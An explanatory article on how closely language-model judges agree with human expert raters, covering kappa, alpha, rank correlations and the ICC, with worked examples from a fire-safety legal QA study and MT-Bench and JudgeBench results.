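# How closely language models' evaluations match human experts' rankings, and what prompting can change

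## What a model judge does and how its agreement with experts is measured

A language model is a computer program, trained on very large amounts of text, that writes a reply to a written instruction (a prompt). A model judge is a language model prompted to assess work, for example by scoring an essay, picking the better of two chatbot answers, or deciding whether a legal answer is correct. The practice is also called "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model. AI developers use model judges to test their systems, and researchers use them to grade work that specialists would otherwise read. How far to rely on the results depends on how closely they match what the specialists would have decided, and a judge can match them well in one respect and badly in another.

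### What goes in and what comes out

In their survey *LLMs-as-Judges*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) treat the judge as a function. It takes the type of evaluation, the criteria, the work itself and any reference material, such as a correct answer. It returns a result, sometimes with an explanation, feedback on how to improve the work, or both.

In pointwise evaluation, the judge gives a single piece of work a score or a label. In pairwise comparison, it picks the better of two pieces or declares a tie. In listwise evaluation, it ranks a whole set, which is the usual arrangement for search results. Depending on the prompt, the judge may give one overall verdict, called a holistic judgement, or a pass or fail on each criterion in a written list, called a rubric. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026)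 had their judges give six yes-or-no verdicts on every chatbot response, including whether it refused the request, was safe and carried warnings, with a one-line explanation for each verdict.

Li and colleagues warn against treating these formats as interchangeable, even though scores imply an order and pairwise choices can be combined into a ranking. A judge that gives answer A a 5 and answer B a 4 may still choose B when it sees the two side by side. It may also choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. So evidence that a judge matches experts in one format doesn't necessarily apply to another.

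The main reason to use a model judge is that expert reading is slow and expensive. A developer who changes a system every week cannot commission a new panel every week. Older automatic methods mostly count overlapping words between an answer and a reference text, which works poorly when there are many good ways to say the same thing. *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on 876 questions about South Korean fire-safety rules that members of the public had sent to a government portal and National Fire Agency officers had answered. Word overlap and a model judge ranked two of the models in opposite orders. When given the right legal documents, a small Korean model called Exaone3.5-2.4B scored 37 on ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with the official answer, while OpenAI's GPT-4o scored only 26. The model judge passed 14% of the small model's answers and 59%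 of GPT-4o's.

That is evidence against word overlap only if the judge was right. Chae and colleagues checked its judgments against people's, and their table of results is convenient for working through the statistics because it is small and has the faults that real validation data usually have.

### Who counts as an expert

The expert reference is the set of scores, choices or rankings that researchers compare the judge's evaluations with. The word "expert" covers a wide range of people.

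In the fire-safety study, the human raters were two of the paper's authors, who work at a graduate school of data science and had no specialist legal training. Chae and colleagues argue that they could still mark reliably because they had the official answers and the relevant documents. That seems fair, since the task was closer to comparing two texts than to interpreting the law, and the official answers supplied the legal expertise. But the study measured agreement with careful lay readers who had an answer key, and a fire-safety lawyer might have marked some answers differently.

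Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025) recruited annotators more formally for *Judge's Verdict*. The annotators were North American professionals with at least a bachelor's degree, relevant domain knowledge and previous experience of the same kind of rating, and they had to reach 80% accuracy in a 350-task pilot before their ratings counted. In other fields, the expert is a practising clinician, a peer reviewer or a published writer.

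The choice of human raters can matter a lot, judging by SummEval, a collection of machine-written news summaries that three experts and five crowd workers each scored from 1 to 5. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, calculated agreement within and between the two groups with Krippendorff's alpha, a coefficient on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The experts reached 0.80 with one another on whether a summary was factually consistent with its article, while the crowd workers reached about 0.5 among themselves on every criterion. Agreement between experts and crowd workers never exceeded 0.25. Each group more or less had its own standard, so a judge that matched one could hardly have matched the other. Even the experts agreed closely only after a second round of scoring, when their coefficient rose from 0.41 to 0.71, according to the SummEval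 paper.

### Verdict, order and level

Suppose a model judge and an expert score the same hundred essays. We can check whether they give each essay the same score (the verdict), whether they rank the essays in the same order, and whether their scores have the same average (the level). If every score matches, the order and average must match too, but the judge can match the expert's order, average, or both without giving the same scores.

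Which of these matters depends on what the scores are for. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, a study of how people rate photographs, gives a rule of thumb. A uniformly generous rater does little harm when the purpose is to pick out the highest-rated and lowest-rated faces, but changes which faces are selected when the purpose is to find every face above a fixed score. The same applies to scores for essays or medical answers.

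A lot of the confusion in this literature comes from papers that measure one of the three and draw conclusions about another.

### The same verdict: raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

For the fire-safety table, GPT-4o both wrote the answers and judged them. Each time, the judge received the question, the official answer and the model's answer, and had to return a single character, 1 if the model's answer was factually correct and sufficiently complete relative to the official one, or 0 if not.

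| | Humans: correct | Humans: incorrect | Judge's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% | 62.1% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% | 37.9% |
| Humans' total | 72.0% | 28.0% | 100% |

Raw agreement, $P_o$, is the share of items on which the two raters give the same verdict:

$$P_o = \frac{\text{items with the same verdict}}{\text{all items}} = 0.612 + 0.271 = 0.883$$

The judge and the humans agreed on 88.3% of answers, but some of that agreement would be expected by chance. If one rater passed 62.1% of answers at random and another passed 72.0% at random, both would say "correct" on 0.621 × 0.720 = 44.7% of answers and "incorrect" on 0.379 × 0.280 = 10.6%, so they would agree on about 55%.

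Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, removes that part. If $p_{Jk}$ is the share of items to which the judge gives label $k$, and $p_{Hk}$ the humans' share, then

$$P_e = \sum_k p_{Jk}\, p_{Hk}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

For the fire-safety answers this gives $\kappa = (0.883 - 0.553)/(1 - 0.553) \approx 0.74$, so the judge's agreement was about three quarters of the way from chance to perfect. I calculated this value from the table in Chae and colleagues' paper. The kappa of 0.88 that they report is the agreement between the two human raters. The paper gives percentages without the number of answers behind them, so we can't calculate a margin of error for the 0.74.

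In this formula, "chance" is the agreement expected from two raters who keep their overall pass rates but assign passes without reading the answers. Critics of kappa have objected for decades that real raters don't behave this way. But unlike raw agreement, kappa accounts for the number of labels. Chance agreement is 50% with two equally common labels and 33% with three, as in a pairwise comparison that allows ties, so 80% raw agreement is further above chance with three labels.

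People often call kappa values of 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", and anything higher "almost perfect". These labels come from a 1977 paper by Landis and Koch, who offered them as personal opinion. Comparing a kappa value with how well humans agree on the same items is much more informative, as discussed at the end of this section.

### When almost everything passes

Kappa behaves strangely when one label is much more common than the other. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, work through a case with 100 items. Each of two raters passes 95 of them. They agree on 90. Raw agreement is therefore 90%, but chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5%, and

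$$\kappa = \frac{0.90 - 0.905}{1 - 0.905} \approx -0.05$$

So two raters who agree nine times in ten get a kappa slightly worse than chance. Feinstein and Cicchetti described this as a paradox in 1990, and *Measuring agreement among several raters* notes that it affects all kappa-type measures.

The result looks less paradoxical once you fill in the table. The 90 agreements are all passes, and each rater failed five items that the other passed. A kappa near zero is reasonable if the goal was to find bad work, because the raters gave no sign that they can recognise the same bad work. They still agree exactly that 95% of the items are acceptable, which is what matters if the goal was to estimate that share. A reader who sees only one of the two numbers can be misled.

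This problem is common in AI safety evaluation, because in many test sets nearly every response gets the same label. Vishnubhotla and colleagues translated chatbot responses into five further languages and checked whether each judge gave the same verdicts across all six versions, which measures a judge's agreement with itself rather than with humans. On questions asking for advice in regulated fields such as finance, two of the six judges gave matching verdicts on refusal 99.89% of the time, but their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.00 because almost no response was a refusal. On a second set of questions, about violence and other overt harms, refusals were common enough to give a mix of labels. The judges' verdicts matched less often, between 94% and 99% of the time, but alpha rose to between 0.86 and 0.99, which is much stronger evidence of reliability.

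Several statisticians have proposed replacements for kappa. The simplest, the prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa, is just $2P_o - 1$, which comes to 0.80 in the 95% example. Gwet's AC1 uses a different estimate of chance and gives 0.89. Shankar and Bangdiwala favour a third, the B-statistic, at about 0.90. These numbers look healthier, but all three hide the fact that the raters never found the same failure. A pair of figures that Cicchetti and Feinstein suggested does more good: agreement on passes and agreement on failures, each on its own. If $a$ is the share that both raters pass, $d$ the share that both fail, and $p_J$ and $p_H$ are the two pass rates,

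$$p_{pos} = \frac{2a}{p_J + p_H}, \qquad p_{neg} = \frac{2d}{(1-p_J) + (1-p_H)}$$

These are 0.95 and 0 in the 95% example. For the fire-safety judge they are 0.91 and 0.82, which is much more reassuring. Printing the whole two-by-two table is even better and takes only four numbers.

Kappa can also be higher for raters who differ more in leniency, an oddity that is less well known and arguably worse for anyone validating a judge. Shankar and Bangdiwala compare two pairs of raters who agree on exactly 60% of items. In one pair, both raters lean towards passing, with pass rates of 60% and 70%, and kappa is 0.13. In the other, the raters lean in opposite directions, with pass rates of 60% and 30%, and kappa is 0.26. A respectable kappa is therefore not evidence that a judge's pass rate is right.

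### Near misses: weighted kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

On a scale from 1 to 10, a judge that says 7 where the expert says 8 has made a smaller error than one that says 2. Ordinary kappa treats both as plain disagreement. Weighted kappa gives each kind of disagreement its own cost. Let $O_{ij}$ be the share of items that the judge scores $i$ and the expert scores $j$, let $E_{ij}$ be the share one would expect by chance from their separate score distributions, and let $w_{ij}$ be the cost of the mismatch. Then

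$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, E_{ij}}$$

The most common choice is the quadratic weight, $w_{ij} = (i-j)^2$, which counts an error of two points four times as much as an error of one. With only two labels, weighted and ordinary kappa are identical. Researchers now often use both. For example, *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) validates its judge with raw agreement and ordinary kappa for plain labels, and with quadratic weighted kappa for a score on an ordered scale.

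In an invented example, an expert and a judge score five items on a ten-point scale, and the judge scores each item one point higher than the expert does.

| Item | Expert | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 5 |
| E | 5 | 6 |

Raw agreement is zero because no scores match. Ordinary kappa is −0.19, which is worse than chance. Quadratic weighted kappa compares the average squared error of 1 with the 5 expected by chance, giving $\kappa_w = 1 - 1/5 = 0.80$. This reflects the judge's performance more fairly, and is rightly still below a perfect 1.

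Cohen's kappa compares two raters. Krippendorff's alpha extends the same idea to any number of raters, allows gaps where some raters skipped some items, and works on any scale for which one can define a distance between two ratings:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Observed disagreement $D_o$ is the average distance between two ratings of the same item. Expected disagreement $D_e$ is the average distance between two ratings drawn at random from the whole pool. If $p_v$ is the share of all ratings, from all raters together, that equal $v$, then

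$$D_e = \sum_{v}\sum_{v'} p_v\, p_{v'}\, \delta(v, v')$$

Everything depends on the distance $\delta$. Haldar and Hockenmaier set out the three standard options. For unordered labels the distance is 0 for a match and 1 for any mismatch. For scores with equal steps it is the squared difference, $(v - v')^2$. For ordered categories whose steps may not be equal, such as "poor, fair, good", it is

$$\delta_{ord}(v, v') = \left(\sum_{g=v}^{v'} n_g - \frac{n_v + n_{v'}}{2}\right)^2$$

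where $v$ is the lower of the two categories and $n_g$ is the number of ratings in category $g$. The formula counts how many ratings lie between the two categories, so a disagreement across a crowded stretch of the scale costs more than one across an empty stretch.

The judge and humans differed on 11.7% of the fire-safety answers, so observed disagreement is 0.117. The pooled pass rate is (62.1 + 72.0)/2 = 67.05%, so expected disagreement is 2 × 0.6705 × 0.3295 = 0.442, and alpha is 0.735. Kappa was 0.738, and the two are usually close. Alpha is very slightly lower here because it pools both raters' labels and so makes no allowance for the difference between their pass rates. For the five invented items, with squared differences, alpha is 0.78 by the formula above and 0.80 with the small-sample correction that most software applies.

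Alpha can also measure how well a rater agrees with itself. Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three open models three times each, with identical prompts, to decide whether a summary contradicts its article. Alpha across the three runs was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen 3. A model that changes its verdicts this often is unlikely to match another rater's, whatever the prompt.

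Raw and corrected agreement can give very different impressions of the same raters and votes. On a well-known set of votes about chatbot answers, Haldar and Hockenmaier found that human raters matched the majority human vote 82.7% of the time, while their alpha with one another was only 0.478. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, though some of it may arise because a rater's own vote can be part of the majority.

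### The same order: Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau

Rank correlations ignore the scores and compare the orderings. Spearman's rho works from the difference $d_i$ between the rank that the judge gives item $i$ and the rank that the expert gives it. With $n$ items and no ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

Kendall's tau works from pairs of items. A pair is concordant if judge and expert put its two members in the same order, and discordant if they put them in opposite orders. With $C$ concordant and $D$ discordant pairs,

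$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Rho and tau both run from −1, for a complete reversal, to 1, for identical orders. When there are ties, tied items share their average rank, and rho is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. The usual form of tau, tau-b, has a smaller denominator that leaves out the tied pairs.

The judge that adds one point to every score ranks the five items exactly as the expert does. Every rank difference is zero and all ten pairs are concordant, so $\rho = 1$ and $\tau = 1$. But if items need a score of 4 to pass, the expert passes two and the judge passes three. Neither coefficient reflects this difference, because both depend only on order.

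One badly misplaced item lowers rho more than tau, because rho squares the rank differences. If a judge swaps the top two of the five items and gets the rest right, rho is 0.9 and tau is 0.8. If it puts the expert's best item last but keeps the other four in the right order, rho falls to 0 and tau to 0.2. Tau is easier to interpret, since it is the share of pairs the judge orders correctly minus the share it orders incorrectly. This makes it the natural choice when the aim is to say which of two items is better.

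Many papers instead report Pearson's correlation $r$, which uses the scores themselves and measures how close the points lie to a straight line. It also fails to detect when a judge's scores are consistently too high or too low. Han and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical judge that always scores 0.3 points too low and has a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of 0.45. They also compared 54 models with human annotators on whether an answer matched a reference answer, and the results suggest that the problem is common. Thirty-six models reached a correlation of at least 0.80, but only 27 of those had a kappa within or above the range of typical human raters.

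Rank correlation can also make a reasonable judge look poor. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) compared a judge with 16 human experts on a scale of 1 to 5 and found that both had given scores close to the maximum. When nearly every item gets a 5, there is little order to recover and, as with lopsided labels, a trivial difference on a few items changes the coefficient a lot.

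For the fire-safety answers, which have only two possible scores, rho and tau-b are both 0.76. This is slightly higher than the kappa of 0.74 because rank correlation does not measure how strict the judge is.

### The same level: average differences and the intraclass correlation

The direct way to compare levels is to subtract one average from the other. The fire-safety judge passed 62.1% of answers and the humans passed 72.0%, so the judge was 9.9 percentage points too strict. This is the opposite of leniency, which is a rater's tendency to score higher, or pass more answers, than the expert reference does. The judge and the humans disagreed on 11.7% of all answers. In 10.8% the humans accepted the answer and the judge rejected it, and in only 0.9% the reverse happened. GPT-4o was this strict even though it was judging its own answers. Chae and colleagues found that the wrongful rejections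 came mostly where the official answer was short, because the judge treated that answer as complete and marked down extra detail that the humans accepted. Errors that nearly all go in one direction are in some respects preferable, because a sample of expert labels can correct the pass rate.

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, puts verdict and level into one coefficient for numerical scores. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, start from a model of where a score comes from. The score $x_{ij}$ that rater $j$ gives item $i$ is the sum of four parts:

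$$x_{ij} = \mu + r_i + c_j + v_{ij}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $r_i$ is how much better or worse item $i$ really is, $c_j$ is rater $j$'s constant bias and $v_{ij}$ is noise. Write $\sigma_r^2$, $\sigma_c^2$ and $\sigma_v^2$ for the variances of the last three. There are then two versions of the coefficient:

$$ICC_{agreement} = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_c^2 + \sigma_v^2}, \qquad ICC_{consistency} = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_v^2}$$

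Each is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items. A rater's constant bias counts as error in the agreement version but not in the consistency version. Estimating the three variances from $n$ items and $k$ raters requires three mean squares from an analysis of variance: between items ($MS_I$), between raters ($MS_R$) and residual ($MS_E$). The noise variance $\sigma_v^2$ is estimated by $MS_E$ itself, and the other two by

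$$\sigma_r^2 \approx \frac{MS_I - MS_E}{k}, \qquad \sigma_c^2 \approx \frac{MS_R - MS_E}{n}$$

For the five invented items, $MS_I$ is 5, $MS_R$ is 2.5 and $MS_E$ is 0, because the judge adds the same extra point to every item. With two raters and five items, $\sigma_r^2$ is 5/2 = 2.5 and $\sigma_c^2$ is 2.5/5 = 0.5. Consistency is therefore 2.5/2.5 = 1 and agreement is 2.5/(2.5 + 0.5) = 0.83. Liljequist and colleagues recommend routinely calculating both and treating a gap between them as a sign of bias.

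Comparing the two versions can still miss a bias. If the fire-safety answers are scored 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, and the sample is large, the agreement version is 0.74 and the consistency version is 0.75. The small gap suggests a judge with almost no bias, yet its pass rate is ten points too low. Yes-or-no marks vary so much between items that a ten-point shift barely changes the ratio. Comparing the averages directly would reveal the shift, which matters to anyone publishing a judge's pass rate or average score.

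Raters can also have the same average score but use the scale differently. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) point out that on the same five-point scale, one model may use every score while another effectively uses only three. A judge whose scores all fall between 3 and 5 can have a good rank correlation with experts even though it never gives bad work a low score.

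### Single items, whole systems and the human baseline

All of these statistics need something to be calculated over, and there are two common choices. Item-level agreement compares judge and experts on individual pieces of work. System-level agreement first averages the scores of everything that one system or author produced, and then compares the order of the averages. If $J_{si}$ is the judge's score for system $s$ on item $i$, and $H_{si}$ the experts' score, then

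$$\bar{J}_s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J_{si}, \qquad \bar{H}_s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H_{si}$$

and system-level agreement is usually Kendall's tau or Spearman's rho between the two lists of averages.

System-level and item-level agreement can differ enormously. Suppose two chatbots each give a large number of answers, and experts pass 70% of the first chatbot's answers and 60% of the second's. A judge that passes the same percentages but chooses the answers at random would rank the two systems correctly and match their pass rates. Yet it would agree with the experts on only 55% of individual answers, with a kappa of 0.01, so it would be unfit to grade individual answers. Averaging cancels random errors, so system-level figures nearly always look better than item-level ones and are a poor guide to whether any single verdict is right.

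Averaging doesn't cancel an error that favours one system over another, so checking a judge on one system's answers doesn't establish how well it ranks several. In the fire-safety study, the judge passed 59.0% of GPT-4o's answers and 47.3% of those from Exaone3.5-7.8B, the best of the other models, when both had the right documents. The gap is 11.7 points, and the human check showed that the judge was 9.9 points too strict on GPT-4o. If it was equally strict on both models, GPT-4o is still ahead, but if it was about twice as strict on Exaone, the two are level. The published check covers only GPT-4o's answers, so it can't show whether the judge ranked the two models correctly.

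An agreement figure also needs a human baseline, which is how well experts agree with one another on the same items, by the same statistic. Without one, a kappa of 0.65 is hard to interpret. *DeepSurvey* (2026), which tests software that writes literature surveys, found an average kappa of 0.646 between its judge and individual experts, and 0.696 between one expert and another. The judge therefore fell short of a perfect 1 by only slightly more than the experts did. When the judge replaced one human on the panel, Fleiss' kappa (a statistic related to Cohen's, for more than two raters) was 0.640, against 0.658 for the all-human panel. In Han and colleagues' study the human baseline was much higher, averaging 0.801, and four of the 54 judges agreed with the annotators more closely than the annotators typically agreed with one another. Han and colleagues leave open whether that means greater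 reliability or an oversimplified way of judging.

The baseline of expert agreement can vary a great deal within a single task. The SummEval experts reached an alpha of 0.80 on factual consistency but only 0.40 on whether a summary had picked out what was important. A judge with an alpha of 0.5 against those experts would be well below the baseline for consistency and above it for importance.

Agreement between the judge and experts should be measured against the same kind of target as agreement among the experts. Averaging the ratings of 16 experts cancels out their individual quirks, so almost any competent rater will correlate better with the average than with a single colleague. This weakens a result from the study of managerial decisions, which found that its judge's correlation with the average of 16 experts was substantially higher than the correlation between individual experts, and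 took this to mean that the judge followed expert opinion more consistently than the experts followed each other. A matched test would compare the judge's correlation with that average to the correlation of one more human with the same average. Sampling error matters as well. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* handles it well. Its five annotators form ten pairs, and it compares the judge's kappa, with a 95% confidence interval, to the whole range of kappas from those pairs and gives little weight to small differences.

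| Purpose of the judge | What has to match | Suitable measure |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail single pieces of work | Verdict | Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa, with the full two-by-two table |
| Score work on an ordered scale | Verdict, with near misses costing less | Quadratic weighted kappa |
| Stand in for one of several raters, some with missing ratings | Verdict | Krippendorff's alpha, against the human baseline |
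| Pick the best items from a pile | Order of items | Spearman's rho or Kendall's tau over items |
| Decide which system is better | Order of averages | Kendall's tau over system averages |
| Report a pass rate or apply a cut-off score | Level | Difference between the averages or pass rates; both versions of the ICC for numerical scores |

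## Chat answers: the MT-Bench votes and twenty-one model judges

The best-known evidence for model judges comes from chatbot answers. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with human voters about as often as the voters agreed with each other. Researchers still use those votes to test new judges. In 2026, a far larger study tested 21 models on them and found much lower agreement, mostly because of how it counted ties.

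### The 2023 study

MT-Bench consists of 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, maths, coding and the humanities. Every question has a follow-up. For example, one question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and its follow-up asks for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models, ranging from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, a base model not trained as an assistant, answered all the questions and follow-ups.

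The voters were 58 people, mostly graduate students, whom Zheng and colleagues counted as experts because they were more skilled than average crowd workers. For each vote, they read a question and two anonymous answers, then picked the better answer or declared a tie. Some questions, such as those on maths and reasoning, came with a reference solution. The experts judging a travel blog post were careful, educated readers rather than professional writers. LMSYS (2023), the group behind the study, published about 3,300 of these votes.

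GPT-4 received much the same instructions as the voters. It compared each pair of answers twice, with the order reversed the second time. An answer won only if GPT-4 preferred it both times; otherwise the pair counted as a tie.

| Share of identical verdicts | First question, ties included | Follow-up, ties included | First question, ties left out | Follow-up, ties left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
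| GPT-4 and a human | 66% | 66% | 85% | 85% |
| Two humans | 63% | 67% | 81% | 82% |
| Random guessing | 33% | 33% | 50% | 50% |

The well-known figure of "over 80%" agreement comes from the two right-hand columns, which leave out every comparison in which either side declared a tie. For GPT-4 and the humans, this removes more than a third of the comparisons on the first question, leaving 859 of 1,343. According to the vote counts, GPT-4 and the human agreed on only about a third of the excluded comparisons, and two humans on about a quarter. With ties included, GPT-4 still agrees with humans about as often as humans agree with each other, but both rates are much lower.

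Leaving out ties can also make a weak judge look better. Zheng and colleagues ran a second test on 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots. With ties left out, GPT-4 matched the visitors' votes 87% of the time, Anthropic's Claude 84% and GPT-3.5 83%. With ties included, GPT-4 matched 64% of the time, Claude 53% and GPT-3.5 54%. The weaker judges more often gave a different verdict when the order of the answers changed, and these inconsistent verdicts counted as ties, so the first set of figures left them out.

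There are other reasons not to read too much into the 85%. Agreement depends heavily on which chatbots are compared. It was about 70% for closely matched chatbots and nearly 100% for very unequal ones, and the six in this study were very unequal. The voting page also showed GPT-4's reasoning to voters who disagreed with it and asked whether the reasoning was reasonable. Voters said it was in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Any changed votes that entered the totals would have raised agreement. The comparison with pairs of individual humans also favours a judge that tends to side with the majority, a problem discussed in the next section.

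GPT-4 compares less favorably with humans when agreement is corrected for chance. On the 761 pairs with at least two human votes, Haldar and Hockenmaier found a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.396 between GPT-4 and the humans, somewhat lower than the 0.478 among the humans themselves.

### Twenty-one judges in 2026

In March and April 2026, Norman, Rivera and Hughes collected about 541,000 judgements from 21 models made by nine companies (*Reliability without Validity*, 2026). The judgements covered MT-Bench and two other sets of answer pairs. Every judge received the same prompt template, with random sampling turned off and step-by-step reasoning suppressed as far as the model allowed.

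Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built *JudgeBench* because human voters can prefer a plausible or longer answer to a correct one. They took hard exam questions, logic puzzles, competition maths and coding problems, all with answers that a program can check. GPT-4o attempted each problem several times. Where it got some attempts right and others wrong, they paired a right one with a wrong one, which gave 350 pairs of similarly styled answers. The correct choice in each pair therefore comes from an answer key rather than anyone's opinion, and there are no ties.

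The other was RewardBench, a collection of pairs from earlier datasets in which one answer is marked as preferred. It was built to test reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. Some evaluation software loads these pairs with the preferred answer always first. The correct label is then the same for every pair, an extreme case of the lopsided labels described in the previous section, and Cohen's kappa is exactly zero for good and bad judges alike. Norman and colleagues shuffled the order, as RewardBench's own script does, and got kappas between 0.616 and 0.898.

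The next table covers eight of the 21 judges. "Exact match" is the study's name for raw agreement with ties left out.

| Judge | MT-Bench exact match | MT-Bench kappa | JudgeBench exact match | JudgeBench kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.849 | 0.511 | 0.964 | 0.841 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.848 | 0.489 | 0.956 | 0.875 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.841 | 0.465 | 0.664 | 0.283 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.836 | 0.457 | 0.812 | 0.606 |
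| GPT-4o | 0.832 | 0.451 | 0.667 | 0.309 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.828 | 0.430 | 0.868 | 0.715 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.810 | 0.406 | 0.645 | 0.289 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.788 | 0.376 | 0.696 | 0.372 |

On MT-Bench, kappa is 34 to 41 points below exact match for every judge. Norman and colleagues conclude that exact match badly overstates how well judges discriminate, because it counts agreement that would have happened by chance. It does overstate agreement, but chance can't explain a gap this large.

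### What ties do to the number

Take Gemini 3.1 Pro's exact match of 0.849. Removing chance agreement gives the following values of kappa if there are two equally common labels, or three:

$$\kappa_{2\ labels} = \frac{0.849 - 0.500}{1 - 0.500} \approx 0.70, \qquad \kappa_{3\ labels} = \frac{0.849 - 0.333}{1 - 0.333} \approx 0.77$$

The published kappa is 0.511. Chance correction alone would reduce a raw agreement of 0.849 to that figure only if chance agreement were 69%. With two labels, the judge and the humans would each have to pick the same one of the two positions about 81% of the time, but Norman and colleagues describe the MT-Bench labels as balanced. With three balanced labels, a kappa of 0.511 implies raw agreement of about 0.67, not 0.849.

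The likely explanation is that the two figures cover different sets of pairs. Exact match is defined to leave out ties, following the 2023 study, but kappa appears to use all three MT-Bench labels (A, B and tie). When humans declare a tie and the judge picks a winner, the pair is left out of exact match but counts as a disagreement in kappa.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose humans vote on 100 pairs and declare 20 ties, and a judge never declares any.

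| | Humans: A | Humans: B | Humans: tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: A | 34 | 6 | 10 |
| Judge: B | 6 | 34 | 10 |
| Judge: tie | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the 80 pairs where the humans picked a winner, the judge matches them 68 times, so exact match is 0.85 and kappa on those pairs is 0.70. Over all 100 pairs, raw agreement is 0.68, chance agreement is 0.40 and kappa is 0.47, which is within the published range of 0.376 to 0.511. The 20 ties are realistic, since Zheng and colleagues' published counts imply that about a fifth of human votes were ties, even though voters were told to use the tie button sparingly.

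The other results in the study fit this explanation. JudgeBench has no ties among its labels, so the two-label formula should work there, and for most judges it nearly does. For GPT-5.4, which has an exact match of 0.812, the formula gives a kappa of 0.62, and the published value is 0.61. Gemini 3.1 Pro is an exception, with a published kappa of 0.84 instead of the predicted 0.93, but declaring ties on only about 5% of pairs would produce that difference. Krippendorff's alpha is also slightly below kappa for all 21 judges on MT-Bench and almost exactly equal to it on RewardBench. Alpha falls below kappa when two raters use the labels at different rates, as in the fire-safety example in the previous section, and the rates would differ on MT-Bench if humans declare more ties than the judges do.

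So a kappa of 0.511 on MT-Bench reflects both how often the judge picks the same winner as the humans and how often it calls a tie when they do. A judge that picks winners at random when the answers are equally good can still be used to rank chatbots over thousands of questions, because those picks mostly cancel out, but it can't be relied on to show whether a new version of a chatbot is noticeably better.

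Dropping the ties isn't neutral either, because it removes the hardest comparisons. Using Chatbot Arena data, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found a correlation of −0.575 between how often voters declared ties and how far apart the two chatbots were. For judges that give scores, it makes sense to treat the smallest differences as ties. In *ReFigBench* (2026), which tests how well models rebuild scientific figures as PowerPoint slides, the judge picked the same winner as humans only about half the time when the two scores were less than two points apart, but 87% of the time when they were more than ten points apart.

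Norman and colleagues recommend using kappa as the main statistic. When the data include ties, readers also need to know the agreement on decided pairs and how often each side declared a tie. Otherwise they can't distinguish a judge that rarely declares ties from one that judges poorly.

### Votes and correct answers

From the weakest judge to the strongest, kappas span 13.5 points on MT-Bench and 60.4 points on JudgeBench. OpenAI's successive models GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 have almost identical kappas on MT-Bench (0.451, 0.451 and 0.457), but on JudgeBench their kappas rise from 0.309 to 0.487 and then 0.606. Llama 3.3 70B ranks fifth of 21 on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 ranks seventeenth on MT-Bench and fifth on JudgeBench.

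Noise in the votes is surely part of the reason. In the 2023 study, even a single voter and the majority of voters agreed on only about 90% of decided pairs. GPT-4 already matched 85% of decided votes that year, so later judges had little room to improve. The best judge of 2026 reached 85.1%, though this comparison is rough because the two studies handled answer order differently. MT-Bench can still identify a bad judge, but it is close to useless for choosing between good ones.

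JudgeBench leaves more room for improvement, but a judge can do well on it by solving the problem itself and seeing which answer matches. Tan and colleagues found that models scored about as well at judging the pairs as at solving the problems. GPT-4o, for example, got 56.6% as a judge and 54.6% as a solver. A kappa of 0.875 on JudgeBench therefore doesn't establish that a judge shares an expert's taste in essays. OpenAI's o3-mini went from 70.6% at its lowest reasoning setting to 80.9% at its highest, so the 2026 results, with reasoning suppressed, may understate what some of those judges can do.

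The pairs also put GPT-4o at a disadvantage, since it wrote the wrong answers and would presumably tend to judge them correct. When Tan and colleagues built a second set from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's attempts, Claude's score as a judge fell from 64.3% to 44.8%. The original pairs have been public since 2024, so newer models may have been trained on them.

### Position bias and repeatability

Position bias is a tendency to prefer an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. The standard test is to show the judge the same two answers in both orders. If it picks whichever answer comes first both times, it has chosen two different answers, so at least one verdict must be wrong. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes.

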